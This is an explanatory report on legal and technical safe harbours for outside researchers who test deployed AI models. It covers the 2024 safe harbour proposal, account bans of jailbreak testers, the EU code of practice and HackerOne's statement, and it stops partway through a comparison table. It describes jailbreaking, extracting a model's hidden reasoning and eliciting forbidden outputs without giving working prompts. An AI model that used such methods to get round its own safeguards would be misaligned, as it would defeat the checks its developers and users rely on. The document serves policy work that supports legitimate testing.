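# Legal safe harbour for independent researchers who test deployed AI models

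## Why outside testers of AI models ask for legal protection

A safe harbour is a promise or legal rule that protects a person's conduct from legal action or other sanctions as long as they meet stated conditions. In artificial intelligence, the term usually means an AI developer's promise not to sue, report or cut off outside researchers who look for flaws in its products, provided they follow certain rules. The promise covers deployed models, which are already available to users through an app, through a programming interface (API) that takes requests from other software, or as downloadable weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Researchers want this promise because the terms of service, the contract every user accepts, often forbid the requests that a safety test has to make.

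Marco Figueroa, who manages Mozilla's bug bounty programmes for generative AI (schemes that pay outsiders for reports of flaws), ran into such a rule in September 2024. He was trying to jailbreak OpenAI's new model, o1-preview, by wording prompts to get past its built-in restrictions. OpenAI kept the model's raw reasoning hidden, partly for competitive reasons, and had begun to email warnings to users who tried to get at it. eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Has Threatened to Ban Users* (2024) quoted the warning that they could lose access to the model after further violations. Figueroa received one of these emails, but wrote on Twitter that he had overlooked it at first because he was absorbed in red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). 80 Level's *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models* quoted his complaint that the work had put him "on the get banned list".

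Figueroa faced the threat of technical retaliation, in which a company suspends, throttles or blocks a researcher's access because of the testing or the findings. Legal retaliation means suing the researcher, threatening to sue, or going to the authorities for the same reasons. Anyone who tests a released chatbot for dangerous or biased answers may risk both, since the prompts can break the terms of service whatever their purpose. A safe harbour protects good-faith research, meaning testing that aims to find and fix flaws and is carried out in a way that avoids harm.

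### Who tests, and what they have to fear

A developer's own staff have permission to test its models as part of their job. Contractors and invited experts are chosen by the developer and work under an agreement whose terms they can negotiate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests including a safe harbour in such agreements that lists the protected activities and the circumstances in which protection lapses. Independent testers' only contract with the developer is the terms of service they accepted when they opened an account.

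Researchers whom a developer chooses to test its models have less to fear from that developer. When Amazon raised concerns about the security of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in 2026, Anthropic brought in a leading hunter of software flaws to assess them, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). That researcher had nothing to fear from Anthropic, though the US administration began to describe the researcher as a "radical Democrat". But an expert picked by the company is of little use to a public that wants to know whether the company is right. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes this case for independent researchers, arguing that society needs risk assessments from people without commercial or contractual ties to the developer.

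Independent researchers could face four kinds of legal claim. Sending a prompt that the terms of service forbid is a breach of contract. Computer-misuse law, which in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets a company sue anyone who accesses a computer without authorisation or exceeds the access they were given. Copyright law bans circumventing technical protection measures, and a developer might argue that a jailbreak does this. Data protection law applies if a test extracts personal information about other people.

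### The proposal of March 2024

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gave the demand for legal protection its present form. Its 23 authors, most of them at American universities, drew on their own experience of testing models, and one of them, the film concept artist Reid Southen, had already lost an account because of his testing. They borrowed the idea from computer security, where many companies promise not to sue hackers who report what they find, and where the US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research. They also drew on a similar 2022 proposal for research on social media platforms. A security safe harbour covers such things as unauthorised access to accounts, but the paper proposes a broader one that would cover any model behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids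 users to elicit, including hate speech and misinformation.

To show that existing promises fell short, they compared seven developers and their main systems. They recorded whether each developer offered a public API, access to more than finished outputs, a programme for researchers, a bug bounty and a legal safe harbour. They also recorded whether it disclosed how it enforced its rules, justified its enforcement actions and let users appeal. The evidence was mostly the companies' published policies, so the results on protection and enforcement reflect what the companies had put in writing by early 2024 more than how they behaved.

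| Developer and system | Protection for people who test the model | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives some justification for a block | Has an appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Security research; from January 2024 also "academic model safety research" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google, Gemini | None | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | Security research only, at the company's sole discretion | Yes | No | No |
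| Inflection, Inflection-1 | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Security and privacy flaws only, at the company's sole discretion | No | No | No |
| Midjourney, version 6 | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere, Command | Usage policy allows stress tests if the tester reports bad outputs; no legal promise | No | No | No |

OpenAI came closest to what Longpre and colleagues wanted, after widening its safe harbour when it had read an early draft of their paper, but they still found the scope ambiguous. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A safe harbour on those terms gives researchers little protection, because the company can withdraw it just when they need it. Longpre and colleagues made removing that discretion the most important condition of any legal safe harbour.

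Access was just as uneven. Meta let people download Llama 2, and OpenAI showed its model's five highest-scoring candidates for the next piece of text. The other five developers showed only outputs. Where developers ran programmes for researchers, they often did not notify rejected applicants. As a result, according to the paper, research had concentrated on two companies. Testers liked Llama because they could run it on their own machines without risking an account, and OpenAI's models because they were capable, widely used and, in practice, loosely policed.

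Researchers can lose their accounts even when companies enforce their rules loosely. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers have to take this finding largely on trust. The best-documented bans from those years all come from Midjourney, which makes an image generator.

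Southen's suspension is the best known. In December 2023 he showed that users could get near copies of film stills, including one from *Joker*, from Midjourney's newest version with almost no effort. The company revoked his access and wiped his history the same day, according to the AI critic Gary Marcus, who later wrote about the problem with him. More suspensions followed. Without refunds the cost soon ran to hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to start again. The Decoder's *Midjourney will "find you and collect that money"* (2023) reported that Midjourney also changed its terms after the complaints to make users responsible for infringing images. If a user's knowing infringement cost the company money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues saw this as a deterrent to research on copyright. The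 clause covers only knowing infringement, but it arguably applies to a tester who deliberately reproduces a film still to demonstrate the problem.

Tim Boucher, an independent researcher, was making pictures for a book when he found that Midjourney produced nudity unasked from the prompt "dystopian resort", although its rules ban nudity. Journalists got the same result with "beach party". Boucher told the Daily Dot that he lost his account less than 24 hours after an article about the flaw appeared on February 1, 2024. He had received neither an explanation nor a refund when The Debrief's *Whistleblower Who Exposed Midjourney’s Nude Image Generation Banned From Platform* was published. In 2023, a user named Brown wanted to warn about blackmail, so he made fake pictures of politicians cheating on their wives. Futurism noted that Midjourney removed him only after he had posted them on Reddit.

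In each of these cases the ban came after the publicity. That looks like punishment for publishing, but it could also happen if the company noticed violations only when somebody pointed them out, and Boucher's images did appear to break the rules. Without a stated reason or a working appeal, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, and this is a large part of the complaint.

None of these cases involved a lawsuit, so the paper relies on neighbouring fields to show the legal risk. Companies there had used computer-misuse law against security researchers, and platforms had sent cease-and-desist letters to people who studied social media. The paper's nearest AI example is OpenAI's response to the copyright suit brought by *The New York Times*, in which the company alleged that the newspaper's probing of ChatGPT amounted to hacking. A defendant's argument against a large newspaper is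 very different from a suit against a graduate student, but it shows that a developer's lawyers are prepared to describe testing as hacking.

Fear of legal action can deter research even when nobody is sued. From informal talks among themselves and with colleagues, the researchers calling for a safe harbour gathered that people waited for somebody else to go first, studied milder flaws than they might have, and shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. They conceded that this sample was skewed because it left out everyone whom the rules had deterred altogether. This omission probably understates the deterrent effect. However, the evidence comes from people who are asking for the protection, and nobody has counted the studies that did not happen.

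The proposal includes draft wording for two promises it seeks from each developer. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not threaten or bring legal action against anyone doing good-faith research within its vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets the rules for finding and reporting flaws. It would treat the research as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim against researchers for circumventing technical protections, and waive any terms of service that conflicted with the research. If a third party sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith. In return, researchers would test only the systems in scope, report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), avoid disrupting the service, and stop and report it if they came across other people's data.

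These legal protections would shield testers from lawsuits, but a company could still lock them out. The proposed technical safe harbour is therefore a promise not to penalise the accounts of researchers who keep to the same rules. It would include independent review of applications for access, a transparent process for appealing suspensions, and reinstatement where the company had penalised good-faith work. The company would also promise not to limit research merely because the results might hurt it. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, several of the researchers who proposed this said the promise should also cover rate limiting, which slows an account down without closing it.

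The company says outright in the draft on lawsuits that it will not sue, but in the draft on accounts it promises only "all reasonable efforts". Neither draft protects researchers from prosecution. A company can waive its own civil claims, but generating some outputs, especially certain images, is illegal in some countries whatever the reason, and only a government can offer protection in those cases.

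An open letter released on the same day as the paper made the same two requests to a wider audience. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes the letter as saying that the legal safe harbour would "indemnify" good-faith research. Strictly, to indemnify someone is to cover their losses, and the paper's draft promise does not include paying a researcher's costs. More than 300 people had signed the letter within about a week, according to ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools*, and the number later passed 350. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), written by six of the paper's authors, still described none of the seven developers as offering comprehensive protection.

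The comparison of the seven is now out of date. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has included a safe harbour since 2025. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, has launched a voluntary framework for good-faith AI research (Johnson, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, 2026). OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* invites reports of some safety flaws, but not of jailbreaks.

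### Telling a tester from an abuser

An AI company may be unable to tell a test of its model from an attack. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent has to ask it, and the log then shows the same request a poisoner would make. The developer must decide what to do about the account without knowing who is using it. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a decision of this kind. Those researchers were using the model for their own work, and nobody suggests they were testing it. But a company that acts on possible misuse will sometimes act against testers too.

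A published promise to protect researchers seems to make it harder to act against abusers, because anyone can claim to be a researcher. An abuser caught extracting dangerous instructions could cite the safe harbour and demand the account back. Developers also have trade secrets and other people's data to protect, and letting more outsiders probe their models increases the risk that someone will disclose them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), a memo to the US Congress, reported that some companies liked the idea but many legal departments were wary of the risk. Several companies had indicated that they would change nothing until the government required it.

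The legal half of the proposal bases protection on a researcher's conduct, which a court can judge afterwards. Someone who broke the law, skipped the disclosure rules or harmed other users would not qualify, even if they called themselves a researcher, and could be sued as before. The company could still enforce its rules against anyone who doesn't qualify. Later proposals also make protection conditional. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, recommends safe harbours that cover both lawsuits and suspensions, but rejects blanket immunity.

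Klyman and colleagues went too far in their memo when they asserted that safety testing brings no additional safety risk because foreign adversaries would find the same flaws anyway. Adversaries may well find many of them, but wider testing could still add to the danger. The longer paper, which all three had signed, is more careful and concedes that others may disagree about the balance of benefit and misuse, and that the trade-off "deserve[s] more empirical analysis".

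Judging a researcher's conduct afterwards works less well for account suspensions than for lawsuits. A company can wait for the facts before suing, but when it sees a stream of requests about pathogens, it has to decide immediately whether to close the account. If it wrongly leaves the account open, it cannot take back the model's answers. The paper acknowledges this difficulty and offers two ways of deciding whom to trust.

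One proposal is for somebody other than the developer to review researchers in advance. Universities, government bodies or civil society organisations would authorise researchers, each through its own API keys, so that the company could trace any misuse to the organisation that had vouched for the user. The proposal included a pilot through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government programme that shares computing power and model credits with researchers. Meta had set a precedent by giving outside academics access to social media data with the University of Michigan as intermediary. The weak point identified in the proposal is that a developer could pick a few friendly partners and leave out its critics.

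The other way is to review cases afterwards, through an appeal with published criteria and ideally an independent reviewer. The paper's appendix combines the two. Researchers would register their project beforehand, giving names, affiliation, API key, timeline and the forbidden topics they planned to cover. If the company's systems flagged an account with no registration, staff could suspend it. If the account was registered, they would check that the researcher belonged to a recognised institution, that the violations matched the stated plan, and that there was no sign of a breach of the disclosure policy. A company that was still worried could suspend the account and explain why to the researcher's organisation or supervisor. The researcher could then appeal and get a decision within, say, 30 days.

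This would probably distinguish a university laboratory from a criminal fairly well, but it would do much less for people like Southen and Boucher. Neither was working for a recognised research institution, and Southen is the only one of the paper's 23 authors listed without an affiliation. A non-profit could vouch for such people, and the paper names a few that might. But under the shared-key scheme, the non-profit would be responsible for whatever its researchers did, which gives it a reason to be selective about researchers it doesn't know.

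## The European code of practice: who promises what to whom

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks) carry systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published on July 10, 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. The official text is on the Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Measure 3.5 of the code's Safety and Security chapter contains the most detailed safe harbour so far for outside testers of AI models. Developers that sign the code make this promise to "independent external evaluators", so its value depends largely on who qualifies as one.

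### What signatories promise

Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) covers post-market monitoring, which lasts from a model's release until its retirement. It lists methods that signatories should take into account, such as user feedback, bug bounties and support for independent researchers. Signatories can choose among these methods, but they must give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to the model.

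That access covers the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) if there are any, and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. The last may be a "helpful-only" model, which follows even dangerous instructions. Evaluators can test the released version to see what an ordinary user can get out of the model, and the least restricted one to see what an attacker could get by defeating the safeguards. Companies often hide chains of thought, as OpenAI did in Figueroa's case. As a signatory, OpenAI now has to show them to the evaluators it selects, unless an exemption applies.

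The developer decides how to provide access, and can use an API, invite evaluators to its premises, supply the hardware or release the weights. It must also publish criteria for assessing applications. The criteria, the number of evaluators and the security measures can differ for each kind of access, so a company could let dozens of people test the released version and only two or three test the unrestricted one. The chapter's glossary does not define "adequate", so the developer makes the first judgement about what is adequate.

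Signatories may use the evaluators' results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and need permission before training a model on them. They also promise not to take any "legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for testing or for publishing what they find, as long as the evaluators:

1. do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the developer has expressly allowed it;
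2. do not intentionally access or use sensitive user data unlawfully, and limit, keep private and delete any they come across;
3. do not deliberately put the public's safety or security at significant risk through the way they use their access;
4. do not use their findings to threaten the developer, its users or other companies in the supply chain;
5. follow the developer's public disclosure procedure, which can normally hold back publication for at most 30 business days.

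On paper, this commitment is stronger than what Longpre and colleagues asked for in 2024. Signatories promise not to retaliate by technical means, rather than just to make reasonable efforts not to, and the code does not give them sole discretion to judge a researcher's good faith. But the chapter does not define retaliation against evaluators, provide an appeals process, or specify who decides whether an evaluator has kept to the conditions.

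Evaluators who test a model before its release are covered by different rules in Appendix 3.5 of the chapter. They can get deeper access and more help, but they get no promise against retaliation.

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | People with expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security | Whoever meets the developer's published criteria |
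| What they can examine | Where appropriate, the model's internal signals and raw outputs as well as its chains of thought and least restricted version | The most capable released version, its chains of thought and the least restricted version |
| Time and resources | Enough time (at least 20 business days suits most tests), computing power and engineering support | Free access; nothing more specified |
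| Developer's use of test data | No storage or analysis of prompts and answers without permission | Only to assess and mitigate systemic risk; no training without permission |
| Protection from retaliation | None in the code | Yes, on the five conditions |
| When the developer need not involve them | The model is "similarly safe or safer", or an early search finds nobody qualified | The model is "similarly safe or safer" |

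Evaluators who test a model before release usually have an agreement with the developer, so they can negotiate their own safe harbour. Those who don't negotiate one have no safe harbour under the code.

### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

A developer doesn't have to give evaluators access to a model that is no more dangerous than a safe reference model the developer has chosen. The reference model can be one that was on the market before the chapter was published, or a later one that has passed the code's full risk assessment and whose report has reached the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The developer must know the reference model well, which is presumed if the developer built it, and must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

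The developer then compares the new model with the reference. The new model must not create any materially different way for the harm to occur. It must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, although the developer can disregard small gains that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also not know of any difference in design, abilities or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to make the new model materially riskier.

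Developers make this comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a company might have to open a model to experts on cyberattacks but not to experts on biological weapons. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model will often qualify for the exemption. A new flagship model that clearly outscores its predecessors should not, at least for the risks that its new abilities affect. If developers apply the test honestly, the exemption therefore leaves the most important models open to evaluators.

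Outsiders will find it hard to check whether an exemption is justified, because the developer sends its justification to the AI Office and need not publish even a summary of its risk report for an exempt model. If the reference model on which the exemption relies later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or comply in full.

The exemption applies only to access. The promise not to retaliate, which comes two paragraphs later in the measure, has no exemption. But if only people the developer has selected count as evaluators, that promise may protect no one testing an exempt model, because the developer may not have selected anyone.

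### Selected evaluators, or anyone who tests?

The glossary defines "independent external" but not "evaluator". To count as independent external, an individual or organisation must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must be free from its control in reaching conclusions. At first sight, a student with an ordinary ChatGPT account would qualify.

On a wide reading, the promise protects any independent person who evaluates a signatory's model. The drafters often added a label when they meant a particular group, such as "adequately qualified" evaluators or evaluators "pursuant to Appendix 3.5", and the promise against retaliation has no such label. The disclosure procedure in the fifth condition must be public, which would be a little odd if only a few people under contract could use it. A developer can also provide access by releasing the weights, in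 which case it doesn't choose who evaluates the model, since everyone who downloads it has the same access. Signatories also accept that the purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk should guide the interpretation of every measure, and protecting more testers serves that purpose.

On a narrow reading, the promise protects only the evaluators whom the developer has selected. It refers to "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means the people in the preceding paragraphs, who apply, meet the criteria and receive access. Two of the conditions fit this reading, as the third is about how evaluators use "their access" and the fourth makes an exception for disclosure under "pre-agreed policies and timelines". The same measure uses a broader term, "independent researchers", when listing ways to monitor a model, but the promise does not use it.

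The best argument for the narrow reading is the glossary's definition of independence, which ends with the words "including through contractual safeguards and suitable conflict of interest policies". The glossary also defines "including" to mean that whatever follows is the minimum required. On a literal reading, then, nobody is "independent external" without contractual safeguards for their independence, and the terms of service that users click to accept are unlikely to contain any.

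The narrow reading fits the text better, so a researcher with an ordinary account should not rely on Measure 3.5 unless the developer confirms in writing that it applies to them. The wide reading is still worth arguing in a dispute. It is most convincing for models with downloadable weights, although the developer of such a model may have no account to close. The AI Office could settle the question without rewriting the code, because signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with the Office's guidance.

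If the narrow reading is right, the code does not help people like Southen and Boucher, who tested Midjourney as ordinary customers. Their subjects might not have qualified either, because evaluators get access to study systemic risks. The chapter specifies four that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the examples to draw on include sexual images made without consent but not copyright, which was Southen's subject.

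### What a signature means, and who has signed

A company joins the code by sending the Commission a form signed by someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive. The company appears to make its promise to the Commission and not to the evaluators, who have a promise from the company only if their access agreement contains one.

The code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the AI Act legally requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and to assess and mitigate the risks. Article 55 does not require them to protect outside testers, so only the code contains that promise. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with Article 55, although adherence is not conclusive evidence. According to European Commission guidance, enforcement against companies that adhere to the code will focus on whether they keep their commitments under it.

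A developer that does not sign the code has to show by other means that it complies with the AI Act. It could do so with a gap analysis, which compares its own measures with those in the code, and it may face more requests for information and for access to its models. It might therefore have to explain to the AI Office why it offers researchers no safe harbour, but researchers could not rely on that for legal protection.

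A signatory can also withdraw at any time, and the chapter has no rule for evaluators whose work is under way at the time. A signature does not carry over to a new version of the code, so signatories can decide whether to sign each update. The AI Office intends to review the text at least every two years, which would put the first review no later than July 2027.

The Commission's list of signatories names 21 companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In addition, xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has also accepted Measure 3.5. An earlier version of the list had 28 names. Eight small firms have since disappeared from it, with no reason given, and one has joined.

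The promise probably covers fewer companies than the list of signatories suggests, because the chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and many of the smaller signatories probably make none. The drafters assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these duties, according to their statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The drafters warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years, and wanted the Commission to limit the duties to the most advanced ones.

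Meta has not signed the code. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) quoted Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complaining of the code's "over-reach". Google signed even though its executive Kent Walker thought the code might slow down AI in Europe. Inflection and Midjourney, which Longpre and colleagues compared with Meta and four other developers in 2024, are also missing from the list of signatories. Midjourney, the company behind the best-documented bans, has therefore promised nothing under the code. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list either.

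### How the drafters arrived at the text

The code's first draft included outside testing, but as a step before release. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quoted a requirement for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", testing that the AI Office or suitable third parties might carry out. The second draft, from December 2024, had better terms for evaluators, who would have received time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access to models on request.

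Industry objected strongly to that. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that it went far beyond normal practice, in which developers give selected assessors access under strict security and confidentiality rules. The paper said the code should recognise other kinds of outside scrutiny after release, such as external research, responsible disclosure and bug bounties.

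The third draft followed on March 11, 2025, with comments due by March 30, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The drafters reported in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had received 336 submissions on the previous version. The draft now had separate measures on external assessment before and after release. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, another industry paper from the same register, asked for both to be optional. It argued that the Act lets companies choose between internal and external testing, that the science of evaluation is young, and that few outsiders are qualified to assess these risks. It also asked for less emphasis on access to the inner workings of models. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally* noted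 that some trade bodies called the external assessments "burdensome".

The shortage of qualified evaluators is a fair objection to compulsory testing before release, because a launch may be waiting for the results. The objection is weaker after release, because evaluators can apply at any time and a shortage doesn't delay anyone.

Civil-society groups wanted more outside scrutiny but disagreed about whether the third draft provided it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought safeguards in general had become weaker since the first draft, but welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to excuse themselves from external assessment. The think tank cep said in its *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that the draft severely restricted external audits. It expected this to favour dominant companies because they can more easily do the work in-house. Both groups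 also criticised the loss of whistleblower protection, which matters more to a developer's own staff than to outside testers.

Others focused on who would do the testing. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* supported requiring external evaluation of some models, on the grounds that independent evaluators bring a wider range of expertise and make the results easier to trust. The think tank interface wanted third-party assessment by default, unless a four-week search found no qualified evaluator. It also proposed that the AI Office accredit evaluators so that developers would feel safe sharing information with them.

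In the final text, the 16 commitments on systemic risk became 10, and the rules on outside testing moved into Measure 3.5 and Appendix 3.5. Industry succeeded in having "non-restrictive" access replaced with "adequate" access for people whom the developer selects, but failed to make external assessment optional. Before release, a developer can go without outside evaluators if an early search for them fails. The text's example of such a search is a public call lasting 20 business days, the four weeks that interface had suggested. But the drafters added the exemption for similarly safe models and left out accreditation.

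Neither of the two industry papers objected to a promise not to retaliate. Their concerns were access and how many outsiders developers would have to let in. This makes sense if the promise covers only people the developer has vetted, since such a promise places little burden on the developer. A promise to every user who claimed to be testing the model would probably have met more resistance.

### The position in late 2026

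The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026, the date reported in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that it can demand documents and order corrective measures. These powers are for enforcing the Act, so if a signatory broke its commitment under the code by closing an evaluator's account, the Commission would still have to show a breach of the Act before fining it.

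On August 24 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions about Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, who reported this in December in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, contrasts it with the very cooperative supervision of the previous year. During that year, the Commission said it would not necessarily treat a new signatory's incomplete implementation as a breach of the code.

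The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the drafters of the chapter had urged the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100. With so few staff and several large developers to supervise, the office may not prioritise the treatment of individual evaluators unless somebody complains.

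The AI Office has also started work on who should count as a suitable evaluator. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), dated June 12, invited experts to an online workshop, planned for July 15, on the independence and qualifications of external evaluators. The workshop was to focus on evaluators that developers engage and exclude the experts the Commission can appoint for its own evaluations. No resulting requirements were known as of early December. Formal standards would make it harder for a developer to pick friendly evaluators, but they might also exclude capable people without institutional backing.

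Web searches in early December 2026 also found no selection criteria from any signatory, although some may exist on the companies' own sites. This is a serious gap because Measure 3.5 requires signatories to publish such criteria, and the narrow reading protects only the people who meet them. Until a developer publishes its criteria, researchers don't know how to qualify, and outsiders cannot tell whether its promise covers anyone.

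## The promises companies publish themselves

Researchers who don't qualify as evaluators under the EU code, or cannot tell whether they do, have to rely on what each developer promises the public. Developers usually put these promises in a disclosure policy or in the rules of a bug bounty. Two policies can both contain a section headed "Safe Harbor" and still offer very different protection, so researchers should answer five questions before they start testing:

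1. Does the policy cover the model's behaviour, or only the security of the company's software? A promise about software helps someone who finds a way into the company's servers, but may not help someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison.
2. Does the company waive its terms of service for research? If it only promises not to sue, the tester is still breaking the contract, and the company can give that as its reason for closing the account.
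3. Who decides whether the researcher acted in good faith? If the company alone decides, it can deny protection to anyone whose findings embarrass it.
4. Can the company withdraw its protection later? Researchers need to know which rules apply if the policy changes between the test and the publication.
5. Does the company help if a third party sues? A developer can give up only its own claims, but it can still confirm that it had allowed the testing.

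### HackerOne's standard statement

HackerOne (2026) announced its AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20, a ready-made statement that companies can adopt if they run their bug bounties through the firm. Since 2022 HackerOne has offered a similar statement, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, for security research on ordinary software. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told Johnson that the Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith hacking had reassured security researchers, but that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For example, a chatbot that can be talked into making racist jokes may have no security flaw.

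HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* defines good-faith research more broadly than the company's definition for ordinary software does. It covers accessing or using an AI system to test, evaluate, investigate or correct a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". The words "unintended outcome" include the model's behaviour, which the software definition leaves out. Researchers must design their work to avoid any harm to individuals or the public, and must use what they learn primarily to make the system or its users safer or more secure.

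Work like Reid Southen's on copied film stills may not meet that last requirement, because it helps film artists more than it helps Midjourney's users. A company could argue that he doesn't qualify for protection because copyright is neither a safety nor a security issue. HackerOne also says some conduct may not count as good faith, such as demanding payment for findings, doing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, or copying a system to build a competing product.

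The company's specific promises apply only to research that somebody reports to it while the programme is active. A researcher who publishes without telling the company cannot rely on them. Someone whose tests find nothing wrong would be wise to report that too, because the wording contains no exception for such research.

A company that adopts the statement exempts the research, "on a limited basis", from any part of its terms of service or acceptable use policy that could interfere with it. For example, a ban on asking for dangerous instructions would not apply to a researcher testing whether the model gives them, but the rest of the contract would stay in force. The exemption also weakens the usual reason for closing a researcher's account, but the statement does not promise to keep accounts open. It covers legal retaliation but not technical retaliation, which is what Marco Figueroa,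 Southen and Tim Boucher faced.

The company also promises not to sue researchers or report them for good-faith research, even if they bypass technological measures that protect the system. This addresses the worry that a jailbreak might count as circumvention under copyright law. However, the promise about bypassing applies to "the AI system in scope", and according to HackerOne's guidance, adopting the statement does not change the scope of a company's programme. Researchers should check that the model they want to test is on the company's list of products open to testing.

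If a third party sues a researcher, the company will take steps to make it known that the researcher acted in good faith, if the researcher asks and the company has the information. It doesn't offer a lawyer or money. Such a statement could help a researcher accused of unauthorised access, because the company is the one that can authorise it. It would help much less against a film studio suing over copied stills, since the studio's rights don't depend on what the company allowed.

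A company cannot authorise research on systems that belong to other companies. This matters for AI because many products run on another company's model. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, for instance, requires researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's model to OpenAI. Anyone who tests a shop's chatbot may similarly need one promise from the shop and another from the model's developer.

The statement does not specify who decides whether research was in good faith, or whether a company can take protection back. HackerOne advises in its guidance that a company should not decide alone that a researcher has acted in bad faith. The two sides should try to agree and, if they can't, look to best practices and standards. HackerOne also advises companies not to remove protection retroactively unless there is clear evidence of bad faith, in which case the protection never applied.

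This is good advice, but it protects researchers less than a promise in the statement itself would. HackerOne doesn't say who settles a dispute, and testers of AI models have fewer established practices to appeal to than hackers do. Even so, researchers are better off with a statement that doesn't say who decides than with one that lets the company decide. If a dispute reached court, they could ask the court to apply HackerOne's definition to their conduct without first showing that the company had misused its discretion.

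No major AI developer is known to have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbour statement. HackerOne named no adopters when it launched the statement, and mentioned Anthropic only as a customer. When Anthropic published new rules for its HackerOne bug bounty on May 7, 2026, the programme's record had blank fields for both the AI safe harbour and the older Gold Standard. OpenAI uses a rival platform, Bugcrowd, while Google, Microsoft and Meta take reports through their own sites. These four companies cannot adopt the statement through a HackerOne setting, but they could put the same promises in their own policies.

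### What six developers promise

The table below compares HackerOne's wording with Anthropic's bounty rules, Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* (2026), Meta's *Terms & conditions*, and the reward or disclosure rules of OpenAI, Google and xAI. All six developers except Meta have signed the safety chapter of the EU code. The OpenAI and Google versions are the oldest, and either company may have changed its rules since.

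| Policy and date | Covers model behaviour? | Waives terms of service? | Who judges good faith? | Can protection change? | Help if a third party sues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne's statement, January 2026 | Yes | Yes, to a limited extent | Not stated; guidance advises against the company alone | Guidance advises against retroactive removal | Confirms good faith on request |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | No | No | Anthropic | Yes, but earlier reports stay under the old policy | None |
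| OpenAI, July 2024 | Yes, but no reward for jailbreaks | The policy overrides conflicting agreements | Testing rules name no judge | Unclear | Unclear |
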